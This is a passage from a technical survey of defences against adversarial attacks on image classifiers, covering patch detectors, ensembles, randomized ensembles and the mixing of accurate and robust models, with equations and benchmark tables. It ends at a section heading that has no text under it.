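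PatchCURE needs more training than PatchCleanser. The masking procedure has nothing to train, but the layers have to adapt to the limited exchange between tokens and to missing features. Xiang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ViT on ImageNet while randomly masking the features at layer $k$, and trained the convolutional version from scratch. An operator therefore has to train the model as well as run any extra passes, and should check the new model for negative flips.

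### Detecting a patch without recovering the answer

An operator who can send doubtful images to a person may need only a warning. *PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2023) runs an unmodified ViT repeatedly, each time making it ignore a different region of the image. It accepts the original answer if every run agrees, and otherwise issues a warning. At least one run ignores the adversarial patch, so if the model classifies the clean image correctly in every run, an attacker can't change the answer without triggering a warning.

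PatchCensor needs no training and certifies 67.1% of ImageNet images against a 2% patch, more than the recovery methods above. But its guarantee is weaker, because an attacker can still trigger a warning on every image and stop the system from answering automatically.

False warnings also reduce fidelity. PatchCensor matches the original ViT's 81.8% clean accuracy, but this figure includes correct answers that come with a warning. Only 67.1% of clean images get a correct answer without a warning, so about 15% get a correct answer with a false one. Xiang and colleagues count such warnings as errors when they use PatchCURE for detection. Its fastest version then reaches 64.7% on both clean and certified accuracy at 196.8 images per second. A detector that masks the full image reaches 74.3% on both but handles only 2.5 images per second.

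*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports a detector that certifies almost every image it classifies correctly, while the other detectors in its comparison leave many more correctly classified images uncertified. *MRCert* (2026) deals with incoming images that may already contain a patch. An operator can't check PatchCleanser's certificate on such images, because the check requires a clean image and its correct label. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy estimates what share of similar images is safe, but an operator can't use it to determine whether a particular incoming image is one of them.

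## Ensembles of similar models

An ensemble runs several models on the same input and combines their outputs, usually by averaging their probabilities, whereas smoothing and masking run one model on many altered copies of an input. This section covers ensembles whose members all have the same aim, unlike some two-model mixtures, which use one model for accuracy and the other for robustness.

Averaging $M$ models of equal size takes about $M$ times as much computation and memory per query as running one. It also improves accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs. If three classifiers each get 10% of inputs wrong, and their errors are independent, a majority vote gets 2.8% wrong. Accuracy under attack may not improve as much, even though the attacker has to fool several models at once.

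### When one perturbation fools every member

The 2.8% comes from multiplying probabilities, which is valid for inputs that arrive by chance. An attacker instead searches for an input on which the members fail together, and needs only one within the threat model.

Suppose two members each have a flat decision boundary at distance $\rho$ from an image, and the angle between the directions to the two boundaries is $\theta$. The smallest $\ell_2$ perturbation that crosses both boundaries has size

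$$\frac{\rho}{\cos(\theta/2)}$$

If the directions coincide, the smallest joint attack has size $\rho$, so the second member adds no protection. If they are perpendicular, the size is $1.41\rho$. Using 16 members with mutually perpendicular directions raises it only to $4\rho$. With two flat boundaries, a joint attack is impossible only if the directions are exactly opposite.

Perpendicular gradients may not help at all against an $\ell_\infty$ attacker. If one member of the ensemble uses only the left half of the image and the other uses only the right half, their gradients are perpendicular. But the attacker can change every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$, so the same perturbation can fool the first member on the left half and the second on the right half.

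Experiments confirm that ordinary ensembles are weak. *Strength in Numbers* (Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) averaged the outputs of two CIFAR-10 networks trained without adversarial training. The pair had 38% accuracy under a 20-step attack at 8/255 but only 2% under 500 steps. *CARE* (2024) tested ensembles on security datasets. One black-box attack always fooled a single decision tree but fooled an ensemble of trees only half the time. Two other black-box attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time against every ensemble except one made of neural networks.

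### Training the ensemble as one model

Grefenstette and colleagues then trained the pair adversarially as if it were a single network. At each update, a seven-step attack looks for a perturbation that fools the average prediction $\bar p(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i p_i(x)$. Both members then change their weights to reduce

$$L\big(y, \bar p(x)\big) + L\big(y, \bar p(x')\big)$$

where $x'$ is the attacked image. The members start from different random weights, and nothing else makes them differ.

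The base network was a WideResNet 28-10. For comparison, Grefenstette and colleagues trained a single network with a width of 15 instead of 10. The number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width, so this network is about 2.25 times as large as the base network and slightly larger than the pair. They also averaged two networks that they had adversarially trained separately.

| Design | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 500-step PGD |
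|---|---|---|
| One network | 84% | 44% |
| One wider network | 85% | 47% |
| Two networks, trained separately | Not reported | 47% |
| Two networks, trained jointly | 87% | 52% |

Joint training added five points of robust accuracy without increasing the computation per query. Going from two members to four raised clean accuracy by only one more point, and accuracy under a 20-step attack stayed at 52%.

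The four members of the ensemble classified clean images poorly on their own, with accuracies from 49.0% to 79.1%, compared with 87.6% for the ensemble. Under the strongest attack, the most robust member scored 43.9% and the ensemble scored 49.7%. An operator who ran only one member at busy times would therefore lose both accuracy and robustness. The ensemble may do better because each member is more confident, and so has more influence, on the images where it is robust, but Grefenstette and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

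Ensemble members trained together can compensate for each other's weaknesses, but members from different sources may not. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) combined several image encoders in one vision-language model and found that the least robust encoder limited the robustness of the whole system.

### Averaging separately trained robust models

Separate training is simpler, and it can still be useful. Saligrama and Leclerc (2020), in *Revisiting Ensembles in an Adversarial Context*, averaged adversarially trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with $\ell_2$ perturbations of size 0.5:

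| Number of members | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 68.7% | 71.2% | 72.5% | 73.1% | 73.4% |
| Clean accuracy | 88.3% | 88.9% | 89.1% | 89.4% | 89.2% |

The second member brings more than half of the total gain in robustness, and the last eight bring 0.3 points.

Saligrama and Leclerc also traded the extra robustness for fidelity. They trained eight members against weaker attacks, of size 0.22, which reduces clean accuracy less. At an attack size of 0.5, this ensemble matched a single model trained at 0.5 (68.79% against 68.73%), and its clean accuracy was 93.95% instead of 88.30%. An undefended network scored 94.64%. The ensemble therefore recovered almost all the lost clean accuracy, but it required eight times the computation per query. They tested only with PGD, so a stronger attack could change the comparison.

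In theory, averaging can also lower robust accuracy. For the usual loss functions, the worst-case loss of an averaged model is never higher than the average of its members' worst-case losses, but this bound doesn't limit the number of errors. Suppose two members are robust on opposite halves of the images, and each is extremely confident when an attack fools it. An attacker can then fool their average on every image, although each member alone has 50% robust accuracy. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that averaging logits has no worst-case guarantee even when every member is robust.

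### Newer comparisons at equal computation

In *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) present MRBoost, which adds members to an ensemble one at a time. It tries to maximise the ensemble's smallest margin across all training images and permitted perturbations. The margin is the weight of the votes for the true class minus the weight of those for the strongest wrong class. The researchers report that MRBoost beats earlier ensembles and large single models.

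Measurements from Dbouk and Shanbhag's 2023 paper cast doubt on the second claim. They counted the arithmetic operations per query and attacked each design on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Design | Operations per query | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-20 | 81 million | 73.18% | 41.99% |
| Four ResNet-20s, MRBoost | 324 million | 76.96% | 46.34% |
| One MobileNetV1 | 312 million | 79.01% | 46.22% |
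| Four MobileNetV1s, MRBoost | 1.2 billion | 80.14% | 49.36% |
| One ResNet-18 | 1.1 billion | 80.96% | 48.72% |

At about 320 million operations, the single MobileNetV1 is as robust as four ResNet-20s and two points more accurate. The ensemble is 0.6 points more robust but 0.8 points less accurate at just over a billion operations. Dbouk and Shanbhag conclude that an operator who wants both robustness and efficiency can simply train a larger network.

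This result doesn't directly contradict *Strength in Numbers*. *Strength in Numbers* (Grefenstette et al.) widened the same architecture, while the 2023 comparison allows the larger network to have a better design. An operator can also choose a better design, so the 2023 comparison is closer to the operator's actual decision. However, it covers only small networks trained without the synthetic images that produced most of the recent progress on RobustBench.

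### Training members to differ

Other methods make the members different to try to prevent one perturbation from fooling them all. GAL (2019) penalises members whose gradients point in similar directions, on the reasoning, as summarised in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), that such members share a larger set of adversarial examples.

ADP, also from 2019, makes members disagree about the wrong classes. It minimises

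$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} L\big(y, p_i(x)\big) - \alpha H\big(\bar p(x)\big) - \beta \log\det\big(V^{\top}V\big)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the average prediction, and each column of $V$ holds one member's probabilities for the wrong classes, scaled to length one. For two members the determinant is $1-\cos^2\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between their columns. It is zero if both members split their remaining probability among the wrong classes in the same proportions, and one if they put it on entirely different classes. An attack that pushes one member towards "truck" should then do less to push the other one there. But all the members still learn to recognise the right class from the same data, and nothing in the loss stops them from relying on the same fragile features to do it.

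DVERGE (2020) targets those features more directly. Cai, Ning and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble-in-One*, describe its two steps. For an image $x_s$ and an unrelated image $x_t$, it first finds a slightly altered $x_s$ that one member confuses with $x_t$ internally:

$$x' = \arg\min_{\|z-x_s\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\| f_i^{\,l}(z) - f_i^{\,l}(x_t) \big\|^2$$

Here $f_i^{\,l}$ is the output of layer $l$ in member $i$. The altered image $x'$ still looks like $x_s$ to a person. DVERGE then trains the other members to give $x'$ the label of $x_s$, so that they don't share member $i$'s weakness. With $M$ members there are $M(M-1)$ such pairings, which is 6 for three members and 56 for eight, so training time grows with the square of the ensemble's size.

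TRS (2021) trains ensemble members to be smooth as well as to have different gradients. A gradient describes a model only very close to an image, so if gradients change quickly, two members can have different gradients at the image and still share an adversarial example a short distance away. The paper's bounds show that low transferability requires both smooth members and dissimilar gradients.

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break thirteen published defences, including the earlier ensemble methods ADP and EMPIR. EMPIR mixes networks of different numerical precision. DVERGE and TRS make transfer attacks much less successful, but this is a weaker property than robustness, because a transfer test only measures whether a perturbation built for one member also fools another. Even if it doesn't, a different perturbation could fool both.

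More recent work combines diversity with adversarial training. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023) trains on perturbations chosen to fool both the ensemble and every member, and reports that attacks fool all the members at once less often than after ordinary joint training. *LOTOS* (2024) reports that its diversity training made ensembles of three adversarially trained networks more robust at similar clean accuracy, but that comparison used only black-box attacks.

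Cai and colleagues tried to keep the benefit of diversity without running several models on every query. They give every layer of one network two or more interchangeable versions, so that a ResNet-20 contains about two million paths. They train randomly chosen paths against each other's weaknesses, as DVERGE does, then deploy a single path. They report that this one network is more robust than ensembles of eight networks trained with earlier methods, but their white-box attacks changed pixel values by only 0.01, about a third of the usual 8/255.

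### Randomized ensembles

A randomized ensemble stores several models but picks one at random for each query, so it takes only as much computation per query as a single model. It still needs memory for all of them. The attacker may know every member's weights but not which member will be used.

Suppose an ensemble uses one of two members, chosen at random with equal probability, and both classify a clean image correctly. The expected accuracy under attack is zero if a single perturbation fools both members, one half if the attacker can fool at least one member but no single perturbation fools both, and one if neither can be fooled.

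Suppose that out of 100 images, 30 have no perturbation that fools either member, 30 have perturbations that fool either one but none that fools both, and 40 have a perturbation that fools both. A single member has 30% robust accuracy, because the attacker knows which model to target. Choosing a member at random for each query raises this to $30 + 30/2 = 45\%$. This is an average over draws, and an attacker who can resubmit the same image gets a new draw each time. On the 30 images where no perturbation fools both members, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 99.9% of the time. Random choice also affects fidelity, because an ordinary input on which the members disagree can get a different answer from one query to the next.

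In 2020, Pinot and colleagues reported large gains from a randomized pair of networks. They adversarially trained one network, then trained a second on the first one's adversarial examples. They evaluated the pair by running PGD on the average loss of the two members, which seems the natural way to handle randomness. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed why this attack can miss adversarial examples.

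For example, suppose an attacker can move an image by a distance of at most 1. The first member misclassifies the image after a move of 0.9 to the right, and the second after a move of 0.9 upwards. The average loss is highest on the diagonal, so the attack moves the image 0.71 to the right and 0.71 upwards. Neither member misclassifies the result, and the evaluator records 100% accuracy. Moving the image straight to the right would have made the first member misclassify it and cut expected accuracy to 50%.

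Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, goes through the members one at a time. It steps towards the nearest decision boundary of each and keeps the step only if the ensemble's expected accuracy doesn't rise. They rebuilt the randomized pairs and measured these robust accuracies at 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet:

| Dataset | Pair, average-loss PGD | Pair, ARC | First member alone, PGD | First member alone, ARC |
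|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 65.99% | 52.01% | 53.55% | 49.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | 61.10% | 40.71% | 45.66% | 42.36% |
| CIFAR-100 | 33.37% | 17.45% | 22.29% | 18.36% |
| ImageNet | 35.92% | 19.54% | 24.33% | 21.03% |

On CIFAR-10, the pair appeared to be 15 points better than the single model under PGD, but it was 5 points worse when ARC was used against the pair and PGD against the single model. Part of that loss comes from the difference in attacks, since ARC is also slightly stronger than PGD against the single model. When both are attacked with ARC, the pair is one to two points worse on three datasets and three points better on SVHN.

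But the SVHN figure for the pair must be too high. The second member has no robustness, so an attacker can always fool it, and ARC fools the first member on 51% of images. Dbouk and Shanbhag found that in the best setting for the average-loss attack, the first member was used about 90% of the time. At that rate, expected accuracy can't exceed about 49%. Randomization therefore brings no real benefit on any of the four datasets.

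Members that resisted each other's adversarial examples did no better. Three DVERGE networks each withstood about 87% of the attacks built for the others. When Dbouk and Shanbhag picked among them at random, accuracy was 43.36% under average-loss PGD but 14.88% under ARC. If the attacker could fool only one of the three at a time, accuracy would be about two thirds. At 14.88%, at least two of the three were wrong on at least 78% of the images.

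### When randomization helps

The 2023 paper gives an exact condition for two members. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be their error rates under attack, and let $q$ be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either member but not both. A randomized pair is more robust than its better member if and only if

$$q > |\eta_1 - \eta_2|$$

Picking each member half of the time is then always the best choice, and it gives an error rate of $\frac{1}{2}(\eta_1 + \eta_2 - q)$. For the 100 images above, $\eta_1 = \eta_2 = 0.7$ and $q = 0.3$, so the error rate is 0.55.

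Two equally robust members satisfy the condition whenever $q$ is above zero, so randomizing between them can't reduce robustness. Pinot and colleagues' design does badly because its second member has $\eta_2 = 1$. $M$ members with the same error rate $\eta$ can't have a combined error rate below $\eta/M$, which limits the possible gain.

Dbouk and Shanbhag used these results to design a training method, BARRE. It adversarially trains the first member in the usual way. Each new member starts from the weights of the previous one and trains on attacks against the whole randomized ensemble, including itself, which keeps it from becoming an easy target. Between training epochs, the method recalculates how often to pick each member. Its CIFAR-10 results under ARC are:

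| Network | Single model, clean / robust | Separately trained members | BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, 5 members | 73.18% / 41.99% | 73.90% / 45.77% | 76.28% / 47.35% |
| MobileNetV1, 5 members | 79.01% / 46.22% | 78.89% / 49.57% | 79.55% / 49.91% |
| ResNet-18, 4 members | 80.96% / 48.72% | 80.99% / 51.43% | 83.54% / 52.13% |

BARRE adds three to five points of robustness without extra computation per query or loss of clean accuracy. Four-member versions came within about 0.1 points of the robustness of MRBoost ensembles that run all four members on every query. However, picking at random among networks that differ only in their starting weights already gives 70% to 90% of BARRE's gain.

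The operator needs memory for four or five networks and more training, since every attack on the growing ensemble requires gradients from all its members. The gains are also far from the theoretical limit. If five ResNet-20s were each as robust as the first and no perturbation fooled more than one of them, the error rate would be 11.6%. BARRE's error rate was 52.65%, so most successful perturbations still fool several members.

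### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

An operator can also build an ensemble inside one network. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) first turn each image into a stack of copies at several resolutions. For CIFAR-10, the copies are 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide, are scaled back up to full size, and include random noise, shifts and changes in colour and contrast. The network processes the whole stack in one pass.

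They then attach a small linear classifier to each of several intermediate layers. An attack that makes the final layer see a car often leaves earlier layers still seeing a dog, so the layers can serve as members of an ensemble. A plain average would let one badly fooled layer dominate, so they combine the layers with a rule called CrossMax:

1. Subtract each layer's highest logit from all its logits, so that its top class scores zero.
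2. Subtract from each class the highest score that any layer gives it.
3. For each class, take the median score across layers, or the $k$-th highest.

Suppose three layers give "dog" logits of 2, 3 and 4 and "car" logits of 10, 1 and 1. The averages are 3 for dog and 4 for car, so car wins because of the first layer alone. After the first step of CrossMax, the dog scores are −8, 0 and 0, and the car scores are 0, −2 and −3. The second step changes nothing because the highest score for each class is already zero. The medians are 0 for dog and −2 for car, so dog wins.

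Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, without adversarial training. Light adversarial training raised these to 78% and 51%, which would have been the best results on RobustBench. They also showed that images optimised against the model come to resemble the target class. Many robust models have this property, so it seemed to suggest that the gradients were meaningful and the robustness was real.

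Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the defence masked its gradients. To check the original attack, they retrained the model's last layer so that every input was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack found it only 60% of the time. The random alterations made the loss extremely jagged, and CrossMax made it more jagged still, probably because the layer that determines each class's score keeps changing during the attack.

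Their main remedy was to build the attack on a version of the model that averages the layers, then use the resulting images on the real one. They trained the defence with the released code and attacked 100 test images, adding one technique at a time:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Built on the averaging version | 32.6% | 22.2% |
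| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and draws, different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a second attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Zhang and colleagues couldn't directly attack the models behind the 72% and 78% claims, which were larger or had longer or adversarial training, because their developers hadn't released them. But the version they did test lost more than four fifths of its CIFAR-10 robustness to techniques that were already standard. The defence needs only one pass per query, but an adversarially trained network is far more robust and also needs only one.

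Fort found an error in the attack code of an earlier version of the re-evaluation. The code ran several attack stages in a row and measured each stage's perturbation from the output of the previous one, so the total could far exceed 8/255. The corrected attack saves its images to disk, and a separate program checks them against the original images and the unmodified defence.

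## Mixing an accurate model with a robust one

An operator can keep the deployed model for its accuracy and add an adversarially trained one for its robustness. *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off* (Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023) proposes mixing the two models' probabilities. Unlike weight interpolation, this works for any two classifiers with the same set of classes.

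If $g_i(x)$ and $h_i(x)$ are the probabilities that the accurate model $g$ and the robust model $h$ give to class $i$, the mixture picks the class with the highest

$$(1-\alpha)\,g_i(x) + \alpha\,h_i(x)$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the deployed model, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the robust one.

### The margin condition

Suppose an attack makes $g$ certain of a wrong class $w$. The true class $y$ then scores $\alpha h_y$, and class $w$ scores $(1-\alpha) + \alpha h_w$. The mixture still prefers $y$ to $w$ if

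$$h_y - h_w > \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

The other wrong classes get nothing from $g$, so $h$ only has to rank $y$ above them.

Now suppose the image is clean and $g$ is certain of the right answer, but $h$ prefers a wrong class $w$. The true class scores $(1-\alpha) + \alpha h_y$ and the wrong one scores $\alpha h_w$, so $g$ corrects the mistake if

$$h_w - h_y < \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.7$, the threshold in both conditions is $0.3/0.7$, or about 0.43. Here are four invented cases in which the image shows a dog:

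| Case | $g$ is certain of | $h$: dog, cat | Mixture: dog, cat | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked, $h$ confident | Cat | 0.80, 0.15 | 0.56, 0.41 | Dog |
| Attacked, $h$ unsure | Cat | 0.55, 0.30 | 0.39, 0.51 | Cat |
| Clean, $h$ wrong but unsure | Dog | 0.35, 0.50 | 0.55, 0.35 | Dog |
| Clean, $h$ wrong and confident | Dog | 0.10, 0.80 | 0.37, 0.56 | Cat |

At $\alpha = 0.5$ the threshold is 1, and the margin between two probabilities cannot exceed 1. An attacker who can make $g$ certain of a wrong class can therefore fool the mixture on every image. The mixture can resist such an attacker only if $\alpha$ is above 0.5.

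Attackers can make $g$ almost certain of a wrong answer. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, attacked an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 20-step PGD. On the attacked images that the network got wrong, the average gap between its top two probabilities was 0.998, larger than the 0.982 on clean images it got right.

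The bound on $g$'s influence is also the reason to mix probabilities instead of logits. With probabilities, an attacker can't push $g$'s contribution to any class above $1-\alpha$, but logits have no such limit.

### Why the robust model's confidence matters

Raising $\alpha$ lowers the threshold, which preserves more of $h$'s robustness but lets $g$ correct fewer of $h$'s mistakes. If $h$ were equally confident in its right and wrong answers, correcting half of its mistakes on clean images would mean losing about half of its robust accuracy. Mixing therefore helps only if $h$ has larger margins when it is right under attack than when it is wrong on clean images.

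Bai and colleagues found this difference in an adversarially trained ResNet-18:

| Answers from $h$ | Average gap between top two classes | Median gap |
|---|---|---|
| Right, under attack | 0.768 | 0.933 |
| Wrong, on clean images | 0.434 | 0.378 |

At $\alpha = 0.7$, the gap between $h$'s top two classes is above the threshold of 0.43 for more than half of the attacked images that $h$ classifies correctly, and below it for more than half of the clean images that $h$ misclassifies. But $g$ may not be able to correct all of those mistakes, because when the true class ranks third or lower, $g$ has to overcome a larger gap than the one in the table.

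Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, found the same pattern in all the robust models they checked on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. A new model may not show it, so an operator should measure the margins before relying on a mixture.

### A constant weight and its certificate

The simplest version uses one $\alpha$ for every input. When Bai and colleagues mixed two ResNet-18s and attacked the mixture with PGD, robust accuracy rose sharply around $\alpha = 0.5$, from near zero to more than 30%, about two thirds of $h$'s own. A rise near this point is expected because the measured median margin of 0.933 equals the threshold at $\alpha \approx 0.52$. Clean accuracy fell only slowly as $\alpha$ increased above 0.5.

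The operator can change $\alpha$ at any time without retraining, whereas TRADES needs a newly trained network for each balance between accuracy and robustness. Bai and colleagues mixed an ordinary network with a TRADES network trained at $\beta = 6$ and compared the mixtures with TRADES networks trained at $\beta = 0.1$ and $0.3$. At similar clean accuracy, the mixtures were clearly more robust under 20-step PGD.

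The mixture runs two networks, so part of its advantage could come from its size. To test this, Bai and colleagues trained a single TRADES network as large as the mixture and found no improvement over the smaller one. But they reused the smaller network's training settings, which they think probably didn't suit the larger one. The test therefore doesn't rule out a better single network that uses as much computation per query as the mixture.

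The margin condition also gives a certificate. If $h$ provably keeps a margin of at least $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ for its top class everywhere within a distance $r$ of the input, the mixture provably keeps $h$'s answer there, whatever $g$ does. When each of $h$'s probabilities changes at a rate of at most $L$, and $m$ is its margin on the unaltered input, the certified radius is

$$r = \frac{m - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}{2L}$$

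With $m = 0.8$ and $\alpha = 0.7$, this is 46% of the radius that $h$ would have alone.

For a robust model built by randomized smoothing, Bai and colleagues derived a larger $\ell_2$ radius:

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha h_y) - \Phi^{-1}(\alpha h_{y'} + 1 - \alpha)\Big)$$

Here $y$ is $h$'s top class and $y'$ is its runner-up. If their probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05 and $\sigma = 0.5$, the radius is 0.82 for $h$ alone but 0.21 for the mixture at $\alpha = 0.7$.

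An operator could try to recover the lost radius by smoothing $h$ with more noise and using $g$ to restore clean accuracy. Bai and colleagues compared such mixtures with a single classifier smoothed with less noise that had the same clean accuracy. With the first formula, the mixture certified more images at large radii and fewer at small ones. With the second, tighter formula, the single classifier could certify more images. Bai and colleagues suggest that smoothed classifiers are poorly suited to mixing because they are often right with low confidence. The certificate also covers only images that $h$ classifies correctly.

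Most adversarially trained networks have no certificate, so a mixture that uses one still depends on margins measured by attacks.

### Adaptive smoothing

The best weighting of the two models depends on the input. The accurate model $g$ is the better choice on clean images and on images attacked to fool only the robust model $h$, because perturbations built for $h$ usually don't fool $g$. The robust model is better on images attacked to fool $g$.

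Bai and colleagues therefore trained a third network to choose $\alpha$ for each image. They proved that some choice of $\alpha$ makes the mixture right whenever either model is right, but their proof uses the true label to choose $\alpha$, so it doesn't show that a network can learn to make this choice.

Bai and colleagues' mixing network is a modified ResNet-18 that takes intermediate features from both models, whose weights stay frozen. It is based on a 2017 detector of adversarial images. Carlini and Wagner had reduced that detector's detection rate to nearly zero by attacking the detector and the classifier together, so Bai and colleagues trained the mixing network on attacks that were also designed to lower $\alpha$ and make the mixture rely on $g$ when it shouldn't.

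Robust models withstand attacks on their training images far better than attacks on test images, so $h$ seldom fails during training. A mixing network trained only to make the mixture's answers correct therefore gets few examples that teach it when to prefer $g$. Bai and colleagues added a second training signal that labels each image according to which model the network should favour.

The strength of the training attacks made a large difference:

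| Design | CIFAR-10, clean / AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean / AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Robust model alone | 84.92% / 53.09% | 69.17% / 36.98% |
| Mixture, trained on white-box PGD | 92.07% / 40.02% | 83.96% / 26.37% |
| Mixture, trained on AutoAttack's PGD attacks | 91.51% / 42.78% | 80.90% / 32.94% |

Even with the stronger training, the CIFAR-10 mixture loses 10.3 points of robust accuracy to gain 6.6 points of clean accuracy. The trade-off is much better on CIFAR-100, where the mixture loses 4.0 points of robust accuracy and gains 11.7 points of clean accuracy.

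For their strongest models, Bai and colleagues restricted $\alpha$ to a narrow range when the mixture was in use. In one CIFAR-100 mixture, $\alpha$ stayed between 0.84 and 0.99, so an attacker with full control of the mixing network could raise the threshold only from 0.01 to 0.19. Restricting $\alpha$ limits the damage from a fooled mixing network, but also how much weight the mixture can give $g$ on clean images.

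### MixedNUTS

MixedNUTS replaces the mixing network with a formula that increases the difference between $h$'s confident and unsure answers. It uses only the predicted label from $g$ and gives that class a probability of one. The assumption that $g$ is certain then holds exactly, and the operator doesn't need access to $g$'s scores or weights.

The method changes $h$'s logits in three steps before the softmax:

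1. It rescales the logits for each image to have mean zero and standard deviation one.
2. It adds a constant $c$ and applies GELU, a smooth function that pulls negative values towards zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged.
3. It raises the size of each result to a power $p$, keeps its sign, and multiplies it by $s$.

The transformation helps because it can change which images have the larger margins. If it enlarged every margin without changing their order, adjusting $\alpha$ would have the same effect. Bai and colleagues illustrate the first step with logits of $(0.9, 1, 1.1)$, where the model has a mild preference, and $(-2, 1, 1.1)$, where two classes compete closely. Ordinary softmax gives margins of 0.035 and 0.049, so the model looks slightly more confident in the second case. After rescaling, the margins are 0.51 and 0.03. Close competition is probably more common when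 $h$ is wrong, so the operator wants small margins in those cases.

To choose $s$, $p$ and $c$, Bai and colleagues attack $h$ on 1,000 images and record the smallest margin found for each image that $h$ still classifies correctly. They then try 512 combinations of the three parameters. For each combination, they set $\alpha$ so that 98.5% of these margins (99% for ImageNet) stay above the threshold. They keep the combination that puts the fewest of $h$'s mistakes on clean images above the threshold.

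The search takes less than ten seconds on a laptop. On one GPU, the attack takes about one hour for CIFAR-100 and nearly three hours for ImageNet. Neither step uses $g$, so the operator can update the deployed model without repeating the search.

On 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, a constant-weight mixture without the transformation had 77.6% clean and 39.9% robust accuracy. MixedNUTS had 82.8% and 41.6%.

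The transformation makes the mixture's probabilities hard to use as confidence scores. For CIFAR-100, the chosen $\alpha$ is 0.986, so $g$ adds only 0.014 to the probability of its chosen class. If the transformed $h$ gives each of the 100 classes about 1%, the mixture picks $g$'s answer but gives it a probability of only 2.4%. An operator whose customers use the scores would have to recalibrate them or take them from another source.

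### What the mixtures gain and lose

These results use much stronger base models than the tests above. For CIFAR-10, adaptive smoothing used a slightly different robust model, with 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy. The last column is in billions of arithmetic operations per query.

| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Accurate | 98.50% | 0.00% | 30.0 |
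| | Robust | 93.27% | 71.07% | 121.0 |
| | Adaptive smoothing | 95.23% | 68.06% | 117.3 |
| | MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% | 151.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Accurate | 91.38% | 0.00% | 30.0 |
| | Robust | 75.22% | 42.67% | 77.6 |
| | Adaptive smoothing | 85.21% | 38.72% | 117.3 |
| | MixedNUTS | 83.08% | 41.80% | 107.6 |
| ImageNet | Accurate | 86.18% | 0.00% | 68.8 |
| | Robust | 78.92% | 59.56% | 68.1 |
| | MixedNUTS | 81.48% | 58.50% | 136.9 |

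The best result is on CIFAR-100, where MixedNUTS has 7.86 points more clean accuracy than the robust model and only 0.87 points less robust accuracy. Adaptive smoothing gains 9.99 points of clean accuracy there but loses 3.95 points of robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, robust models are already almost as accurate as ordinary ones, so mixing helps less. MixedNUTS gains 1.92 points of clean accuracy and loses 1.36 points of robust accuracy, while adaptive smoothing loses more robust accuracy (2.63 points) than it gains in clean accuracy (1.98 points).

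An operator who has already deployed the accurate model will care more about how much accuracy mixing loses. MixedNUTS is 3.3 points less accurate than that model on CIFAR-10, 8.3 on CIFAR-100 and 4.7 on ImageNet. The error rate more than triples on CIFAR-10, from 1.5% to 4.8%, and nearly doubles on CIFAR-100. Mixing recovers between a third and a half of the accuracy the operator would lose by switching completely to the robust model.

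On CIFAR-100, the mixture's negative flips make up at least 8.3% of all images, which is the fall in accuracy, and at most 16.9%, which is the mixture's error rate. The mixture is always right when both models are, so every negative flip is an image that $h$ gets wrong with a margin above the threshold. The operator can therefore find likely regressions in advance by looking for ordinary inputs on which $h$ confidently disagrees with $g$.

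### The overhead of a second model

Every query needs a forward pass through both models. The *MixedNUTS* paper reports an increase in computation as low as 24.79%, measured on CIFAR-10 against the robust model, which is by far the larger of the two. However, compared with the accurate model that the operator already runs, the mixture needs 5.0 times as much computation on CIFAR-10, 3.6 times on CIFAR-100 and 2.0 times on ImageNet.

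Both models also have to stay in memory. The number of parameters rises from about 232 million to 500 million for the CIFAR mixtures and from 197 million to 395 million for ImageNet. Adaptive smoothing adds about 67 million for its mixing network, which the operator has to train against strong attacks.

Obtaining the robust model is often the largest one-off overhead. Bai and colleagues could use published networks for these benchmarks, but an operator with its own set of classes would probably have to train or fine-tune a robust model adversarially. "Training-free" refers only to the mixing step, not to producing $h$.

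### Attacks on the mixtures

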